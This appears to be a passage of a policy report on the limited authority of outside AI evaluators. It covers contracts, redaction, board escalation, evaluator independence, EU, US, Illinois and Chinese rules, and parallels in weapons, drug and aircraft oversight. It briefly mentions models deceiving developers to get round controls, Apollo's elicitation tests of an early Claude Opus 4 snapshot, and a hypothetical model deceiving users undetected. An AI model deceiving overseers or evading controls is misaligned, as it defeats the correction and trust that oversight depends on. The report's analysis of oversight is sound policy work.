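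The earlier invented example shows how much public pressure it would take to change a decision. There, needless safeguards cost $50 million, the company counts only $95 million of the harm from a missed crossing, and the probability of a crossing is 18%. For the company, the expected cost is $41 million (0.82 × $50 million) if it adds the safeguards and about $17 million (0.18 × $95 million) if it leaves them off. A critical report would have to cost the company at least $24 million in lost business or goodwill to make it add them.

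An evaluator has the most influence when the company learns early that a critical report is coming. If the evaluator objects in the last week, when acting needlessly costs the company $450 million, the report would have to do about $352 million of damage to change the company's decision, and few evaluations do that much.

When METR assessed four companies in early 2026, it first wrote a private report for each. The companies then approved which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. A process like this lets a company fix a problem before anyone else hears of it, knowing that some criticism will follow if it does nothing.

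The right to publish gives an evaluator little power if its agreement bars it from publishing the findings that matter. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results on such models. If it found that the model was deceiving its users in a way that OpenAI's tests had missed, it could not tell the public while the model remained internal, when public pressure might still prevent a release.

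Evaluators' right to publish has improved, at least on paper. In contract excerpts from 2025, OpenAI required its written approval for publication. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expected different terms in future. Under its new agreement with METR, Anthropic cannot veto publication.

### Disclosing what is missing

A company that can redact a report can make an unwelcome conclusion look weak by removing the evidence for it. Evaluators have therefore asked for the right to describe the restrictions they worked under, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts defined the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator bound by that clause could not freely tell readers what else the contract kept secret.

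In its pilot, Apollo can describe the limits of its work and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This is a good rule, but it can be hard to apply because the most damaging evidence about an unreleased model is usually also confidential.

METR has already used this right, when it disclosed in November how much Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a much broader power than the October announcement's narrow redactions. METR had started the work in August, so older terms may have applied. METR also found that some redactions were "themselves challenging to describe clearly" without giving away what Anthropic wanted removed.

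A disclosure like this can influence a decision if the company would rather release some evidence than have the evaluator report a gap. Legislators can also use it to decide what to demand. It doesn't help much when the company has a respectable reason for secrecy and will accept some suspicion. Readers learn that evidence is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds.

### Going to the board

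Of these options, only taking a concern to the board reaches people who can stop a release. OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee a dissenting evaluator a hearing with the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce's agreement partly makes up for this, because the committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, including anything Transluce cannot publish.

Transluce can also escalate disputes during the pilot. It starts with its contact at OpenAI and can then go to the executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The clause mainly covers working conditions, such as access and redactions. Transluce's description doesn't explicitly provide for using the same route for an alarming discovery, though that would be natural.

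Reporting a finding to the directors is most useful when the finding is serious, secret and early. The directors can read evidence that the public can't, and they can act before there is a scandal. Reporting is much less useful if the full report arrives after the launch. The committee also has no stated duty to reply to Transluce or to explain why it let a release go ahead, so an evaluator might never find out whether the directors took the warning seriously.

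Anthropic's policy gives a dissenting reviewer no such route. METR could presumably write to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trustees have a veto only when the company relies heavily on the marginal risk argument.

### Walking away

An evaluator can refuse an assignment or leave partway through. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly promised independent evaluation, so losing a respected evaluator would embarrass them and might alarm their employees. The threat is strongest before the work begins, when the company still needs an evaluator to announce and can easily improve the terms.

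An evaluator's power also depends on how much it would lose by ending its work with a developer. Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office fund METR, which has never accepted funding from AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing a developer's cooperation would not bankrupt it. But METR makes considerable use of free access to the companies' models, and without that access it would lose evidence it needs for its work.

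Leaving can therefore hurt the evaluator more than the company. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. A wider choice of evaluators improves the quality of testing, but it also makes each one easier to replace. A company that wanted less scrutiny could drop a strict evaluator and keep a more lenient one.

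An evaluator that withdraws may also be unable to explain why. One of the contract excerpts from 2025 required confidentiality for two years, and longer for trade secrets. If an evaluator announced that it had withdrawn over a disagreement it couldn't describe, people would worry but have little to act on. None of the evaluators in the disputes described so far withdrew.

### Is METR independent enough?

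SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges published the essay on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the main objections don't depend on their details.

METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under those rules.

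METR has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it tries to reduce conflicts and discloses any that remain. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. These rules deal fairly well with financial conflicts but not with friendships. People may soften criticism of a friend's work without noticing, and the field is small enough that many of the best-qualified evaluators have friends at the companies.

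Anthropic's own criteria are also about formal ties. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement, but it is less clear whether it meets the operational one, given how much it uses the companies' free tokens.

METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that its judgment is independent, but they didn't threaten a launch. A harder test would be if METR thought releasing a model would be dangerous and its friends at Anthropic badly wanted to release it.

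Gyges's point about staffing has become a little weaker since September. Six people is a serious commitment from METR, which lists 25 technical staff on its website and has money to hire more. It is also taking on work at OpenAI. Six people still cannot follow everything inside a frontier developer, so they will have to choose which parts to examine. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that access also needs expertise and tests that others can repeat.

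Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic volunteered the access, and nothing public suggests it would need anyone's permission to withdraw it. Amodei's essay cites banking supervision as a precedent, but a bank cannot dismiss a government examiner.

METR has tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees the leading companies and would warn the public if something were badly wrong. It gave a similar caution about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The disagreement is with Amodei's suggestion that embedded evaluators could verify whether companies keep their promises, not with METR.

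Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also doubts that suggestion. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify. She thinks evaluators would do more good by investigating open questions and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

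Publishing the evidence is a good answer to the worry about friendships, because readers can easily challenge a biased interpretation of it, but the company must allow publication. Cotra thinks METR came close to this ideal in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, where a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine". METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic fell well short of it.

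## What weight does the law give to outside assessments?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union makes an outside evaluator's finding binding on a developer. California requires large developers to disclose how much outsiders took part in their risk assessments. A European code of practice requires independent evaluations, with exceptions, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A few authorities can take a model off the market, but none needs an independent evaluator's finding to do so.

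### Disclosing what outsiders did

SB 53, the California law behind the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, took effect in January 2026. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards. For each new frontier model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

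A company could meet these duties by stating that it used no third parties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a company to describe how it uses third parties. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls this "a self-described policy commitment" in both states.

The laws also cover only some models. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California, New York and Illinois all use a cut-off of 10²⁶ computing operations in training and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with less computing power would fall outside these rules even if it crossed every threshold in its developer's own framework.

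Disclosure has more force when the company has promised something specific. California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer whose framework promised to delay any release that an evaluator opposed could be penalized for breaking that promise. Only the state's attorney general could seek the civil penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The risk of penalties gives companies a reason to keep their promises about evaluators vague.

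In Europe, more of the information goes to a regulator. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Companies can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's part on severe risks.

A company that signs the code must send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, before putting the model on the market. Measure 7.4 requires the report to include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Measure 7.3 requires it to describe the access and resources the evaluators had, though the evaluators can instead send this information directly to the Office. The Office could then learn, for example,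 that an evaluator had only a week with the model.

### When a company must bring in an outsider

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator. The requirement for outside evaluation is in Appendix 3.5 of the code of practice. Companies that don't sign the code can try to show in another way that they comply with the Act.

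Before launch, a company that has signed must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The code names four risks that every company must consider, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. There are two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets the code's conditions for a safe reference.
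2. The company can't appoint a qualified evaluator even though it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days.

For the first exception, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, so a flagship model that clearly outscores its predecessors wouldn't qualify. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

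A series of small improvements might still escape outside testing. The code lets companies disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. A model that has completed the company's full risk assessment can become the reference for the next model, even if no outsider tested the first. OpenAI raised the same worry about gradual gains with ChatGPT agent. Saturated benchmarks make the problem worse because they can hide real differences between models.

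The second exception depends on how many evaluators are available and who counts as qualified. A company that uses it can still launch the model, but must justify doing so to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception would be hard to justify for cyberattack risks, which several outside bodies already test for, but might be easier to justify for manipulation, where outside testing is less established.

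The code also gives evaluators rights after launch. Under Measure 3.5, companies must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. A company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better for evaluators than the 2025 contracts in which OpenAI required its written approval for publication, but they apply when the public is already using the model.

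The code covers internal models less well. It requires the full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and an internal system like Anthropic's Model 2 might never be placed on the market.

No US federal statute requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator, although companies have pledged to work with such evaluators under the White House Accord. Illinois requires independent audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that California and New York do not.

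Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year. The duty, in section 10(d), starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later.

The developer chooses and may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

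### Does the Illinois auditor judge the risk?

The statute describes an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include publishing a framework, following it, and reporting on new models. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", which is broader than the statute's wording supports.

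Suppose a company's framework requires a committee to review the test results before every release. The auditor would check whether the committee met and had the results. If the committee read them carefully but wrongly concluded that the model was below a threshold, the company would still have followed its framework. Anthropic's own annual compliance check has the same limit, because it excludes "substantive outcomes".

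Two provisions give the auditor some room to go further. Section 10(f) forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and because it belongs to the same section, the audit should cover it. To check compliance, an auditor might have to compare a company's public statements with its internal evidence.

Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would be an interesting case under the ban, because Anthropic's unpublished report was less definite. Anthropic would probably have a good defence, since the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances, and most of the relevant researchers at METR leaned towards the same conclusion.

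The other provision is section 17, which lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law. That law would have to require independent audits of the company's "assessment of catastrophic risks", so the drafters may have expected the Illinois audit to look at the assessment itself. But section 17 only sets the conditions for a federal substitute, and the auditor's instructions in section 10(d) are about compliance.

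The audits will also be infrequent for a fast-moving field. If the time horizon of the best models kept doubling every 110 days, as METR estimates, it would grow about tenfold (2^(365/110)) in the year between audits. An annual audit can still show whether a company keeps its promises, but it will rarely come in time to affect a particular release.

### What follows from a bad finding

If an Illinois auditor finds that a developer has broken the rules, the auditor's report must describe each material deviation and include any recommendations for improvement. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act doesn't require the developer to accept the recommendations, reply to them or delay a model.

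A bad audit carries no penalty of its own, but it could give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. Under section 25, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In the earlier invented example, adding safeguards would cost the company $24 million. A single $3 million penalty would be only an eighth of that, though the publicity might well cost the company more than the penalty.

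An alarming test result doesn't necessarily trigger the law's incident-reporting rules either. Developers must tell the state within 72 hours about a "critical safety incident", which can include a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. But the definition excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", such as Apollo Research's tests of the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers might otherwise avoid running such tests, but it means they don't have to report some of the most useful warnings within 72 hours.

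The law's whistleblower protections don't clearly cover outside evaluators, because they apply to employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. A member of the public can report an incident to the state, but the law doesn't expressly allow an evaluator to break a confidentiality agreement to do so.

Europe comes closer to requiring companies to respond to outside assessments. Under Measure 7.2 of the code, a company must tell the AI Office how it decided to go ahead, including "whether and how" independent evaluators influenced the decision. Anthropic responded to METR's caveats about Mythos 5 in one sentence, saying they were consistent with its own view, which gives little indication of how they affected the release. The AI Office could use the requirement to ask for more. But a company can answer that it considered the finding and disagreed, and the code doesn't make it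 wait for the Office's approval before going ahead.

The code leaves each company to judge whether its model's risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the company defines its own risk tiers or other criteria, explains why they are adequate, and decides whether the model meets them. The company can go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and under Measure 4.2 it may have to restrict the model or take it off the market.

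The company must also include a safety margin for risks such as poor elicitation, later gains in capability, and safeguards that fail. This moves the code towards a cannot-rule-out standard. In the invented trial of novices, the threshold was 20 percentage points and the measured gain was 12. With a margin of 10 points, the company would have to plan for a gain of 22 and treat the threshold as crossed, but with a margin of 5 it would plan for 17 and could carry on. The code requires an "appropriate" margin, and the company chooses the number first.

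### Can the European Union take a model off the market?

The Commission can overrule the company's judgment under powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to check whether a company is complying, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model under Article 92, after consulting the board of national representatives that advises on the Act.

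*Article 92* of the EU AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model for systemic risk, especially after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. An evaluator appointed this way would have a much stronger position than one working under a developer's contract, because the Commission could fine the company for refusing access.

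Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a recall, though the Commission must find the recall "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can discuss the problem with the company first, and make any safeguards the company offers legally binding.

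Article 101 allows fines for companies that don't comply with such a request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

Evaluators working for a developer can't trigger these powers themselves, but they can try to alert the Office. The business news outlet Yicai reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) that the Office has opened a complaints channel for the public and a confidential one for people who work with AI providers. The confidential channel could cover outside evaluators, which would make it broader than the whistleblower protections in Illinois. A report through either channel doesn't oblige anyone to order an evaluation.

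The Office has started to use the first of its powers, which is to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. It is unconfirmed whether the Office has since evaluated a model under Article 92 or requested a measure under Article 93.

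The Commission has at least threatened to restrict, withdraw or recall models. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, that it could do so "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

Staffing may limit how often the Office can challenge a developer's evidence. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. A regulator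 that learns of incidents this way can use its powers only after the harm has happened.

### The American withdrawal of June 2026

The clearest case of a government forcing leading models off the market comes from the United States, where no AI safety statute provides for it. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) reports that President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

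An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports a concern that voluntary review under that draft could become licensing in practice. The final order therefore disclaims any licensing or pre-clearance requirement. Just Security, another legal site, argues that the president couldn't have imposed such a requirement without a statute to support it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

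On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both. Export controls restrict what can go abroad or reach foreign nationals and have their own legal basis. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute at New York University's law school, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic presumably couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough to keep the models available in the United States.

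Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice.

In late June, while the two Anthropic models were still off the market, the government also influenced the launch of GPT-5.6. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, initially limited the models to a small group of organisations vetted by federal officials. Seeing a competitor lose its two best models gives a company a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary process.

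Outside evaluators had no formal part in either decision. The news site PYMNTS attributes the export controls to potential security concerns, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a pattern of case-by-case interventions "without clear rules". If the government has no published threshold, an evaluator can't show that a result falls above or below it, and a developer can't use a reassuring evaluation to claim a right to release a model.

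Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed it on a lack of preparation and expert staff. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details.

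Speed is the best argument for this kind of discretion. The government acted within three days of a launch, much faster than the evaluation and dialogue that Europe's rules describe. But it could use the same discretion to punish a company it disliked or to favour a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so.

### What the bills in Congress would change

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced models. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request. A company that deployed a model without meeting these requirements would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

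As introduced, the bill would require a company to cooperate with the government's tests before releasing a model, but it would let the company release the model even if the results were alarming. The department would also use the results in drafting a plan for permanent federal oversight, so their main effect could come through later legislation.

On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a violation lasting 100 days could cost $25 million, more than the $24 million that the company in the invented example would save by leaving safeguards off. A daily penalty can therefore change a decision that Illinois's penalties probably wouldn't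 change.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than legislation already before Congress.

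An evaluator's finding could become evidence in such a case, which would give it more legal weight than it has under current federal law. But the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophe, which is a very demanding form of the evidence-of-crossing standard. The 18% chance of a crossing that justified safeguards in the invented trial would be far too low. Europe's standard of "serious and substantiated concern" is much easier to meet with incomplete evidence.

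The word "imminent" causes a further problem. Someone who steals a model might not use it for months, and a biological attack could take even longer to prepare. A court might therefore not see the danger as imminent while there was still time to prevent the theft.

There is still a good case for involving a judge. The June withdrawal gave Anthropic an obvious reason to want the government to explain itself to a court before blocking a model, and a hearing could make outside evidence public. A lower standard of proof with quick judicial review would keep that protection and make it easier for the government to act in time.

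Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the final version overrode Illinois's law, the audit requirement could end before the first audit took place. If the current Congress doesn't pass the two Senate bills before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

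### Review before release in China

In China, Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, a company also needs the regulator's acceptance to launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the government as holding "veto power" over the AI products its citizens can use.

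The institute cites China as a warning that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety. It fears that vetting models in advance would give the White House the same leverage. China's rules support this worry because they control what AI products may say as well as whether people can use them. They are weaker evidence of how an authority would handle an evaluator's finding about weapons or loss of control.

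The table lists rules that are in force or enacted, then two of the proposals. "Answer" means the company must explain how an outside finding affected its decision.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Disclose outside work? | Obtain outside work? | Answer it? | Can an authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use; voluntary | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, to the AI Office | Not under the code itself |
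| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | In force since August 2026 | No separate duty | The Commission can appoint experts | No separate duty | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, publicly | No | No | No such power in the Act |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Yes, publicly | No | No | No such power known |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yes, publicly | Yes, an annual compliance audit | No | Not because of a bad audit |
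| US executive order | Signed; framework unpublished | No public rule | Voluntary government access | No public rule | No licensing power |
| US export controls | Used in June 2026 | No | No | No | Yes, by restricting foreign access |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Filing with the authorities | Security assessment; need not be independent | No separate duty known | Yes, before public release |
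| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | To the government, on request | Yes, government testing | No | Only if the company doesn't take part |
| Anthropic's draft | Unintroduced; under revision | Not known | Not known | Not known | Yes, if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk |

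## How do other industries separate testing from deciding?

Governments have long had to decide how much weight to give an independent check before a weapon, drug or aircraft goes into use. Their laws usually give a bad finding a definite effect on the decision to go ahead, but AI evaluators' findings have no such effect. Each of these arrangements has also failed at least once, and official inquiries explain how.

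### Weapons that must wait for a report

In the United States, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major weapons under realistic combat conditions. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The president can remove the director but must tell Congress why, according to the US Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

The armed services run the trials, and the director must approve their plans in writing. Afterwards the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Section 4171 of the US Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* protects this work in several ways:

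- The contractor's employees can't help conduct the tests, except in support roles they would also have in combat.
- An assessment based only on computer models, simulations or paperwork doesn't count.
- The defence committees in Congress receive exactly the same text as the defence secretary, who can add comments.
- The Pentagon can't make its final decision to go beyond "low-rate initial production" until the secretary and the committees have the report.

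The director has no veto, because the law requires a report but not a favourable one. Still, officials who approve a weapon that did badly in testing know that Congress already has the evidence against it. In a study by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, military officials identified significant disputes with the testing office in 42 of the 454 programmes the office oversaw from 2010 to 2014, or about 9%.

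The F-35 fighter exposed a weakness in the rule. The testing office, DOT&E, delivered its report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. By then Lockheed Martin had been producing the aircraft for nearly 13 years, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. Defense One's *F-35 finally approved for full-rate production, years late* (2024) called the approval "more of a technicality" because the company had delivered almost a thousand jets and was already building them at its maximum rate of 156 a year. The law delayed a formal decision that no longer controlled how many aircraft the company built. A test before an AI model's public release has a similar limit if staff have already been using the model heavily for months.

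The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy of the test report. It wrote in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* that the aircraft missed all but one of its goals for availability, reliability and maintenance, and that its gun could not hit its targets. Eight months after the test report came out, staff of some members of the armed services committees still had not seen any version of it. The law also gives Congress no way to object except through its control of the budget.

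A government can also weaken a testing office without changing its legal powers. In May 2025, the defence secretary ordered large staff cuts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from at least 89 to 30 by June 2025, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Partly because of the cuts, the number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

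Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

### The FDA and its advisers

A drug company pays for and runs the trials of its own product, much as an AI developer runs most of its own tests. But the drug company can't sell the product in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and federal law requires the company to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug normally stays off the market.

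For difficult cases, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote, but the vote is only advice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* gives the head of the FDA "sole discretion" over what to do about any matter the committee considers.

The FDA used that discretion with aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. In March 2019, Biogen stopped its two main trials after an independent committee monitoring the data concluded that they were unlikely to succeed. Biogen then reanalyzed the data and thought it saw a benefit in one trial. In November 2020, the FDA put the case to its advisers. Of the 11 advisers, ten voted against approval and one was uncertain, according to a later letter from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021.

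*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), based on an 18-month investigation by staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, describes how the FDA changed the type of approval it was considering after its advisers had voted. For nine months it had considered traditional approval. When its own council of experts also reacted badly in April 2021, the FDA switched to accelerated approval, which allows a company to rely on an indirect sign of benefit, in this case a reduction in amyloid plaque in the brain. It spent three weeks reviewing the drug on that basis.

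By using accelerated approval, the FDA changed the test that the drug had to pass, which made its advisers' answer much less relevant. This route is lawful, and there is a good case for it when patients have a fatal disease and few treatments. An AI company can likewise make an evaluator's results much less relevant by rewording a risk threshold.

The investigators also thought the regulator had worked too closely with the company. FDA and Biogen staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. Their joint briefing document for the advisers did not adequately represent the disagreement inside the FDA. FDA staff once asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's section. The FDA's internal review found that the contacts before the advisers' meeting were appropriate but that a joint document had been the wrong choice. Sharing drafts can correct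 mistakes, as it did when METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, but readers need to know whose judgment they are reading.

Three of the advisers resigned in protest. The advisers' opinion did influence others, however. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of the patients, so the decision removed most of the drug's market. Biogen withdrew the drug in January 2024, according to AJMC (2025), a journal on managed care.

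Other accelerated approvals besides aducanumab's have raised concerns. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, from the health department's inspector general, examined 24 accelerated approvals and found problems with three. The FDA had granted all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. The investigators chose ten of the 24 drugs because people had raised concerns about them, so the report doesn't show that one in eight of all accelerated approvals is doubtful.

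### When the maker's staff act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it in the United States. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so federal law (49 U.S.C. 44702) lets it delegate inspections, tests and even the issuing of certificates to private individuals. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this delegated work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing's employees could decide, on the FAA's behalf, that their employer's aircraft met the rules.

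Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, helps explain why. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they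 reported it.

The best argument for delegating safety checks to an aircraft maker's engineers is that they understand the aircraft far better than a visiting inspector could. But Boeing paid the engineers who did this work and controlled their careers, and the FAA had too few people to notice what they left out. The arrangement worked worst for the parts the FAA understood least, because the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which parts needed attention.

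In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not eliminated them, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

### A private certifier that can block a sale

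The European Union gives some private evaluators a veto. The maker of a high-risk medical device can't legally put it on the market without a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national authority has approved. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

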